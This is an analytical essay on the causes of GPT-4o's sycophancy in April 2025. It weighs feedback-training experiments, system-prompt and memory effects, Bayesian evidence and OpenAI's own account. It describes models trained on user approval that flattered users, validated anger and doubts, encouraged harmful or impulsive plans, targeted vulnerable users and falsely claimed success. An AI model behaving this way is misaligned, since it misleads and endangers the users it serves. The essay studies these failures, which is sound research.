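In *FIGS*, Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight recent models in ten-turn conversations with a simulated user who pressed for a preferred answer. They ran each model once with a baseline system prompt and once with a "factual" prompt, which included an instruction to prioritise accuracy. Sycophancy was lower with the factual prompt in all eight models. The drop ranged from 24.3 percentage points in GPT-6 Astra (from 27.4% of conversations to 3.1%) to 57.0 points in Gemini 3.8 Flash (from 64.4% to 7.4%).

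The factual prompt also made the models' replies colder. The team separately tested whether a model acknowledged the feelings and circumstances a user had shared, described them accurately and left personal decisions to the user. Failure rates rose in all eight models, and the rise was statistically significant in five. In Gemini 3.8 Flash, the rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. About half of the failures under the factual prompt were severe, such as a reply that could have been written for anyone.

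A third prompt combined the rules about evidence with an instruction to be proportionately warm. It cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in the four models that received it, without increasing these failures. With this prompt, Gemini's sycophancy rate was 24.9%, between its baseline rate and its rate with the factual prompt. The team had tuned the prompt by hand against its own scoring rules, so the prompt may work less well elsewhere.

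These results show that a few paragraphs of instructions can change a score far more than some of the training experiments did. Training on rubrics that emphasised agreeable values, for example, added only about 2 points compared with a neutral judge. An outsider who compares two models under different system prompts could therefore easily mistake a prompt effect for a training effect. The results don't show that an instruction to match the user's vibe would raise sycophancy by a similar amount, because the models are much newer than GPT-4o and none of the three prompts encouraged agreement.

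### Adding memory and a prompt to a reproduction

Most of the training experiments that bear on claim 2, that training on user feedback increases sycophancy, compare a model before and after training, both times without the product's memory or system prompt. This isolates the effect of training, but it can't detect a cause that is missing from both tests. If GPT-4o became sycophantic mainly when its new training was combined with a user's stored history, a test without memory would show only part of the effect, and might show none.

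Williams and colleagues' experiment gives a specific reason to expect such a combination, because their chatbot learned to encourage harmful plans selectively, based on notes about each user. Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could teach a model to use stored memories in the same way, even if memory had been fairly harmless before.

Testing for this is much cheaper than testing most of OpenAI's other changes. Memory and the prompt can be switched on and off after training, so two trained models, one with user approval and one without, are enough for all eight combinations of approval, memory and prompt. Let S be the sycophancy rate, with the first subscript showing whether the model trained on approval and the second whether it has memory. The extra effect of having both is

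interaction = (S₁₁ − S₀₁) − (S₁₀ − S₀₀)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rate of sycophantic replies is 10% with neither memory nor approval training, 16% with memory alone, 20% with approval training alone and 40% with both. Approval training then adds 10 points without memory and 24 points with it, an interaction of 14 points. A reproduction without memory would measure only the 10-point increase.

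The memory condition needs several controls:

- a profile of the user who is asking
- a profile of someone else, of the same length
- neutral text of the same length
- nothing at all

The experimenter should also vary the instruction to personalise separately from the profile, because Jain and colleagues' results don't separate the effects of the two. A more realistic version could follow *Recalling Too Well* (2026), which tests sycophancy with three existing memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. These systems extract information from old conversations and retrieve it for new ones. None of them is ChatGPT's memory system, which outsiders can't access through the API.

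A model can also avoid memory-induced sycophancy by ignoring everything it knows about the user, but that would make the memory feature useless. *PersistBench* includes 100 cases in which the right answer depends on a stored fact, and *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model ignores, limits, updates or uses a memory as the situation requires. Either benchmark would show whether a model got a lower sycophancy score by ignoring memories it should have used.

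A reasonable test would run both trained models with four system prompts: the two extracted versions, a version with the matching passage removed, and a minimal prompt. If the matching passage raises sycophancy only in the model trained on approval, that would explain how an old instruction could suddenly become a problem.

These switches cover only how memory and prompts affect the model when it answers. If OpenAI changed how it trained GPT-4o to use memories, reproducing that change would require further training runs with memories in the training conversations.

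### What the rollback rules out

OpenAI ended the episode by restoring an earlier version of the model, which is the best evidence that neither memory nor the prompt was the whole cause. If the prompt alone had been at fault, Sunday's change to it should have fixed the problem. The expanded memory feature seems to have stayed in place throughout. OpenAI's dated notes list no withdrawal, and the company extended the feature to free users five weeks later. OpenAI would be unlikely to keep and extend a feature that had caused the problem by itself.

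The rollback is much weaker evidence about which change in the new model caused the sycophancy. Restoring the old version removed the thumbs reward, the fresher data and any training on the use of memory all at once. It would have worked equally well if the only problem had been that the new model handled memories badly.

The rollback was not a clean comparison either, because the restored model may have run with different instructions from those it had in March. OpenAI said on 29 April that it was also refining its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, and new instructions could account for some of any improvement. OpenAI has published no sycophancy rates for the original March model, the April model before and after the prompt change, or the restored version. The reports that the restored version was still sycophantic make the size of any improvement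 even harder to judge.

According to LatestLY, OpenAI claimed that the update also made the model more proactive and better at solving science and mathematics problems. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reports that OpenAI also claimed better "vibes", formatting and intuition for what users need. A model that has learned to anticipate what people need may also get better at anticipating what they want to hear, though no evidence connects that change to the flattery.

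Neowin also noted that the update was available only in ChatGPT at launch, not through the API. The public examples therefore came from the whole product, with OpenAI's system prompt and, for many users, some form of memory. Developers could not yet give the new model a plain prompt and see how much flattery remained.

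## What an open-model result can show about GPT-4o

Researchers who train an open model on user approval and see it become sycophantic have learned something about that model. What they have learned about GPT-4o is less obvious, because people could draw any of three conclusions from the result:

- Training on user feedback can cause sycophancy.
- It would cause sycophancy in a pipeline like OpenAI's, where thumbs from real users are one reward among several.
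- It did cause the sycophancy of April 2025.

Fire investigators have to make the same distinctions. A laboratory test may show that an electric heater can set a curtain alight. To judge whether it would do so in a particular bedroom, investigators need to know how close the curtain hung and how long the heater ran. To judge whether it did start a fire there, they also need to know whether anyone had left a candle burning, which more heater tests cannot show.

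One clear case in any model, even one unlike GPT-4o, is enough to show that training on user feedback can cause sycophancy. The simulated-user experiments by Williams and colleagues come close to showing this for harmful validation, and the models that Kirk and colleagues trained on real people's ratings also became somewhat more sycophantic. Concluding that such training would make GPT-4o sycophantic, or that it did, requires information about OpenAI's own training. Because OpenAI has named user feedback as an ingredient in the GPT-4o update, it is easy to mistake evidence that feedback can cause sycophancy for evidence that it did so in GPT-4o.

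### Comparing mechanisms

Biologists have a similar problem when they test a chemical on rats to learn about people, and Williams and colleagues borrow the term "model organism" from biology for their study. The philosopher Daniel Steel described the problem as a circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). To know that rats are a good guide to people, a researcher has to know how the chemical acts in people, but a researcher who already knew that wouldn't need to test it on rats.

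Steel's solution is to work out the mechanism's steps in the animal, then check people only at the steps where the two species are likely to differ. Late steps are especially informative, because an earlier difference that affects the outcome will usually show up there too. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a mould poison that readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Evidence about how the human body processes it suggests that people are more like rats in this respect, so the rat results are the better guide.

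If thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback made GPT-4o more sycophantic, it probably did so in four steps. Users approved of agreeable answers, a reward based on their feedback captured this preference, the combined rewards then favoured agreeable answers more than before, and training made such answers more common. GPT-4o could differ from an open model at any of these steps, but the combined rewards already reflect the outcome of the first two.

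If OpenAI published how its combined rewards scored flattering and candid answers to the same requests, with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, outsiders would no longer need to know exactly who pressed the buttons or how OpenAI turned their ratings into a reward. OpenAI hasn't published these scores, so outsiders can compare only the parts of the pipeline that it has described.

### How close the existing experiments come

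The table compares the GPT-4o update with the simulated-user experiment, Han and colleagues' heart-reaction experiment at Meta, and PRISM-X, which used recruited people.

| | April 2025 update | Simulated users | Meta's hearts | PRISM-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | **Not disclosed** | 8 billion parameters, with checks on models of up to 27 billion | 70 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
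| Feedback source | Thumbs from ChatGPT users; **amount and selection not disclosed** | Language models playing users | Hearts from Meta AI users | 68,371 ratings from 1,500 recruited people |
| Algorithm | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning; **exact method not disclosed** | KTO, repeated on the model's latest answers | Repeated training on the best of four answers, with a penalty for drift | DPO on a fixed dataset |
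| Competing rewards | A primary reward and others; **contents and weights not disclosed** | None, though some runs added safety data or filters | Helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3) | None |
| Amount of training | **Not disclosed** | Usually 20 labelled conversations per environment in each round, until ratings levelled off | About 10,000 steps of 128 examples | Ratings from 8,011 conversations |
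| Observed behaviour | Flattery, validation of doubts and anger, encouragement of impulsive acts; **rates not disclosed** | Encouragement of harmful plans, false claims of success, extreme political agreement | More hearts, a more cheerful tone, needless farewells; sycophancy not measured | Sycophancy up 0.50 points on a ten-point scale |

Meta's experiment is the closest match in structure, but no single experiment combined real people's feedback, a competing reward, repeated training on the model's latest answers, and a measure of sycophancy.

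Three findings each come from a different system: training on real ratings increases sycophancy, a reward for approval can weaken other rewards, and repeated training makes the effect much larger. Meta's helpfulness reward might have prevented the rise in sycophancy that PRISM-X found, and repeated training might have little effect with real users, whose preference for agreement is weaker. Only an experiment that combines real ratings, an approval reward alongside other rewards, and repeated training can show whether these effects work together.

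Differences in the amount of training are unlikely to have protected GPT-4o from sycophancy. Williams and colleagues needed only a few rounds of training with a small number of examples in each, while Meta's models were trained on roughly 1.3 million examples. A larger model could be more or less sycophantic, since a more capable model might be better both at spotting users' mistakes and at guessing what they want to hear.

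The competing rewards and how a developer combines them matter much more. Han and colleagues suggest that, instead of using fixed weights as they did, it might be better to optimise for hearts only when an answer also scores highly for helpfulness. Under that rule, a flattering but useless reply would gain nothing from being likeable. OpenAI refers to the "relative weighting" of its rewards, which sounds more like Meta's fixed weights, but it doesn't say whether any reward depended on the score for another.

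PRISM-X may also understate how much sycophancy a model would learn from ratings of full-length answers. When participants gave the original ratings in 2023, the researchers had told the chat models to keep their answers under 50 words, which leaves little room for the gushing praise that ChatGPT's users complained about. But a reward that restrained sycophancy might have made the effect smaller, and nobody knows which of these two opposing biases is larger.

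The "would" conclusion therefore seems more likely than not, but the evidence for it is indirect. It rests on the assumption that ChatGPT's users favoured agreement in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback at least as much as people do in public votes and paid ratings.

### Why success is weak confirmation

Suppose a team trains an open model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and the model becomes sycophantic. How much more confident should we be that this kind of feedback was the main cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025, meaning that the update would have been much less sycophantic without it?

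Bayes' theorem gives the answer once we know how likely the result was under each hypothesis. All the numbers here are invented. Start at even odds, so the probability that thumbs were the main cause is 0.5. If they were, the reproduction succeeds with probability 0.95. If they weren't, it still succeeds with probability 0.8. Then

P(main cause | success) = (0.95 · 0.5) / (0.95 · 0.5 + 0.8 · 0.5) ≈ 0.54

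P(main cause | failure) = (0.05 · 0.5) / (0.05 · 0.5 + 0.2 · 0.5) = 0.20

Success raises the probability from 50% to about 54%, while failure lowers it to 20%.

Reproducing sycophancy in an open model is weak evidence about GPT-4o because success was likely under both hypotheses. If people's ratings favour agreement even slightly, training hard on those ratings will make most models more agreeable, whatever happened inside OpenAI. The experimenters can make success more likely still by choosing generous raters, raising the weight on approval or adjusting the settings until sycophancy appears. If they would have kept adjusting until they succeeded, the probability of success is close to 1 under both hypotheses, and the result provides almost no evidence about GPT-4o.

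Repeating the experiment doesn't help much. Even if four successes were each as informative as the first, they would raise the probability only to about 67%. In practice, later successes would be less informative, because once the effect has appeared in Llama, we should expect it in a similar model regardless of what caused the problem at OpenAI.

Failure is strong evidence in this example only because the experiment is assumed to imitate OpenAI's training well. An experiment that trained a small model on unrepresentative ratings might fail with probability 0.5 if thumbs feedback were the main cause and 0.55 if it weren't. Failure would then lower the probability that thumbs feedback was the main cause only from 50% to 48%. Outsiders don't know enough about OpenAI's pipeline to tell how good their imitation is, so they can't assume that a null result refutes the hypothesis.

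A more informative experiment would look for a result that one hypothesis predicts and the others don't.

### What a study from before the incident adds

Williams and colleagues published their results in November 2024, five months before the GPT-4o update, so they could not have tailored their explanation to fit it. They had already chosen thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the feedback, and anger and impulsive decisions as topics. They had also argued that companies would be drawn to user feedback because it is free and rewards the satisfaction they want to sell.

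The study came before the events of April 2025 but did not successfully predict them. The researchers did not forecast which company would have trouble or when. Their most distinctive finding, the targeting of a small vulnerable group, doesn't match GPT-4o's widespread flattery. Their finding that training on approval can lead to harmful validation did come true, but it was their least specific.

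The study's date doesn't change the Bayesian calculation either, because the result would have been the same whether or not thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback later caused trouble at OpenAI. Someone who knew the study and then learned that OpenAI had just added a reward based on this feedback had good reason to start with a higher prior probability that the feedback caused the trouble. They shouldn't then count the same study again as confirmation.

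This research and OpenAI's explanation agree, but they may not be entirely independent. By April 2025, researchers already regarded human feedback as a likely source of sycophancy. An engineer under pressure to explain a sycophantic model would naturally look there first, and might stop looking once the explanation seemed good enough.

The study's early date matters more for judging responsibility. It shows that the risk was public knowledge before OpenAI released the update, even if the study can't establish that this is what went wrong with GPT-4o.

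### An experiment that would separate the causes

The experiment should start from one fully open model, such as OLMo 3 7B, so that the researchers can change its training data as well as its rewards. They would then vary three things:

- **Thumbs reward:** a reward that predicts users' thumbs, either present or absent.
- **Personality data:** example answers rewritten in a warmer style, or the same answers in their original style.
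- **Fresher data:** recent prompts and answers, or the same number of older ones.

Personality belongs on the list even though OpenAI didn't mention it when explaining the failure. OpenAI wrote in the same post that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, focused on changes to personality and helpfulness.

Every version would also train on the kind of restraining reward that a direct test of claim 3 needs, with its weight held fixed.

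The personality data, the fresher data and the thumbs reward can each be included or left out, which gives eight versions. Both kinds of data are added during supervised fine-tuning, so the researchers need only four fine-tuned models, each of which goes through reinforcement learning once with the thumbs reward and once without. With three random seeds, that makes 12 fine-tuning runs and 24 reinforcement-learning runs. The researchers can test the effect of memory without further training by evaluating each of the 24 finished models with and without it, for 48 evaluations in total.

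| Main cause | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Thumbs reward | The four versions with the thumbs reward are much more sycophantic than the four without it, whatever their data |
| Personality data | The four versions with warmer examples are much more sycophantic, and the thumbs reward adds little |
| Fresher data | The four versions with recent data are much more sycophantic, and the thumbs reward adds little |
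| Memory | All eight versions, including the one with no changes, become much more sycophantic when given a memory |
| A combination | Each change does little alone, but the version with all three is far more sycophantic, perhaps only with memory |

To estimate the effect of each training change, the researchers would compare the 12 models that have it with the 12 that don't. Testing all the combinations is more efficient than it looks because every model contributes to every comparison.

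The combination row needs some care. In the earlier worked example with invented numbers, three equal changes raised agreement from 2% to 7%, then to 19% and 44%. That looks as if the changes strengthened each other, but each one had simply added the same amount to the combined reward. The pattern becomes clear if we convert the sycophancy rate S to log-odds:

L = ln( S / (1 − S) )

In that example, every change raises L by 1.2. If the combined changes raise L by roughly the sum of their separate effects, those effects simply added together. If L rises by much more than that, the changes interacted. OpenAI's statement that thumbs feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift fits both possibilities, so the researchers should report L as well as the percentages.

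With almost no extra work, researchers could also imitate how OpenAI chose its release by having people compare the eight versions and checking whether the one they like best is also the most sycophantic. If so, choosing between candidates by approval would have made sycophancy worse even without a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The design leaves out the possibility that OpenAI reduced the weight on its primary reward. Testing this would take three more reinforcement-learning runs, on a ninth version with a weaker restraining reward and none of the three changes. At the scale of Meta's experiment, the original 24 runs would take roughly 150,000 to 300,000 processor-hours, but a small model would need far fewer.

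Suppose the thumbs reward turned out to be the only change with a large effect. That result might have a probability of 0.6 if thumbs were the main cause in April 2025 and 0.2 if they weren't, again with invented numbers. Starting from even odds, it would raise the probability that thumbs were the main cause to 75%, compared with 54% from simply reproducing sycophancy. The increase is larger because the experiment would also have tested the other suspected changes and found no large effect from them.

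Even this would not prove that thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback caused GPT-4o's sycophancy in April, because the researchers would be guessing at what personality data and fresher data OpenAI used. Their guess about the fresher data would be especially uncertain.

### Which versions of GPT-4o outsiders can still test

Nobody outside OpenAI can run the April 2025 model. As of 18 November 2026, the company's documentation lists two GPT-4o versions still available through the API, from August and November 2024. OpenAI plans to shut both down on 14 January 2027, though it says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Another API model, chatgpt-4o-latest, followed the version in ChatGPT more closely, but OpenAI removed it in February 2026.

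Both remaining versions predate the update by at least five months, so testing them can't show what the update did. Researchers could still use them as baselines by measuring how sycophantic GPT-4o was in 2024, and could save a large set of their answers before January. If the 2024 versions already praised weak business plans, part of the behaviour that users noticed in April must have an older cause.

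The August 2024 version would also be a better starting point for a reproduction than Llama, because it is a version of GPT-4o. Ibrahim and colleagues have already fine-tuned it for warmth through OpenAI's API. A reproduction could collect ratings of its answers, fine-tune it on the best-rated ones and repeat, much as Williams and colleagues did before they settled on KTO.

Few groups can still fine-tune OpenAI's models. OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026. Since 2 July it has also excluded organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop the remaining organisations from starting new fine-tuning jobs. Fine-tuned copies become unavailable when OpenAI retires the model they came from. Even with access, an experiment would lack OpenAI's primary reward, so it would improve the match in only one row of the comparison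 table.

Old conversations are another possible source of evidence. ChatGPT users can export their histories, and researchers could ask people to donate chats from March to May 2025, remove the dates and grade the answers for undeserved agreement. A sharp rise from 25 April and a fall after the rollback would indicate how much the update changed the model's behavior in ordinary use, which no public statistic currently measures. However, donors would not be a random sample, and some people deliberately provoked the model after the complaints spread. The data also couldn't show which part of the training was responsible.

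### Records that would settle the question

OpenAI probably has, or once had, much better evidence than an open-model result can provide. Its staff often test changes separately before combining them, so there should have been versions of GPT-4o with only some of the April changes. After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. If it kept the earlier versions, it could run the new evaluations on them.

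The most valuable record is a version with every April change except the thumbs reward. Versions with a single change would not be enough. In the worked example, each change looked fairly harmless alone, but removing any one from the full combination would have cut agreement from 44% to 19%. If OpenAI never trained a version without only the thumbs reward, it could do so now, provided it kept the data, the code and the starting model.

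Training logs would help with claim 3, that the combined changes weakened the primary reward. They should show the weight on each reward and whether the primary reward's scores stalled or fell as the thumbs scores rose. A falling score would support OpenAI's account. Scores can also stall for other reasons, so the logs are most useful alongside the missing version.

OpenAI's results from testing the finalists on users would show whether the most sycophantic candidate got the most approval. The comparison should also include the March version, because some of the trouble started before the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one of the first signs came that month, when Altman and other leaders received emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

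A court or regulator could compel OpenAI to hand over any of these that it still has, and 42 state attorneys general have already subpoenaed its records on sycophancy. Investigators should ask for the models as well as documents, because comparing two models could show whether the thumbs reward was to blame, while an email in which an employee blamed it would show only what that employee believed.

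### How far to trust OpenAI's own account

OpenAI's staff know which changes went into the update, which evaluations they ran and why they decided to launch. But to learn why the model became sycophantic, they would have had to compare versions, and the company hasn't said that they did. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" in the detailed post it published four days after the rollback began, and it doesn't appear to have published a final one.

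OpenAI's account of the release decision is fairly credible because a company protecting its reputation is unlikely to invent something so embarrassing. The New York Times investigation also supports it through interviews with people who could have contradicted it. Summaries such as Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* repeat the Times' findings and shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

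The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but the Model Behavior team's objections, as the Times reported them, describe sycophancy quite well. Both accounts could be accurate if different testers raised different concerns. Still, OpenAI's wording makes the warning sound vaguer, which is in the company's interest.

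They also differ on motive. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the investigation found OpenAI had optimised the chatbot to increase interaction. OpenAI's post mentions usage only as one measure in its A/B tests. A faulty reward signal is a more comfortable explanation for OpenAI than a commercial goal, because removing the signal lets the company treat the problem as solved, and because it places some of the responsibility on what users like. The explanation may still be true, but its convenience is a reason to want evidence beyond the company's word.

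User demand continued to influence OpenAI after the rollback. OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but reversed the decision within 24 hours because paying customers asked it to, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

OpenAI's statement is still better evidence that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were the main cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy than another successful reproduction would be. Insiders who can see the training run are more likely to name the ratings when the ratings are to blame, whereas an open model will probably become sycophantic whether or not they were to blame in GPT-4o. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose OpenAI would single out the ratings with probability 0.7 if they were the main cause and 0.35 if they weren't, since they would be a convenient example either way. From even odds, its statement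 would raise the probability that they were the main cause to about 67%.

This overstates OpenAI's claim. The company called thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback a likely amplifier of the sycophancy and never said it was the main cause. Even a reader who trusts OpenAI completely can conclude only that the feedback probably contributed.
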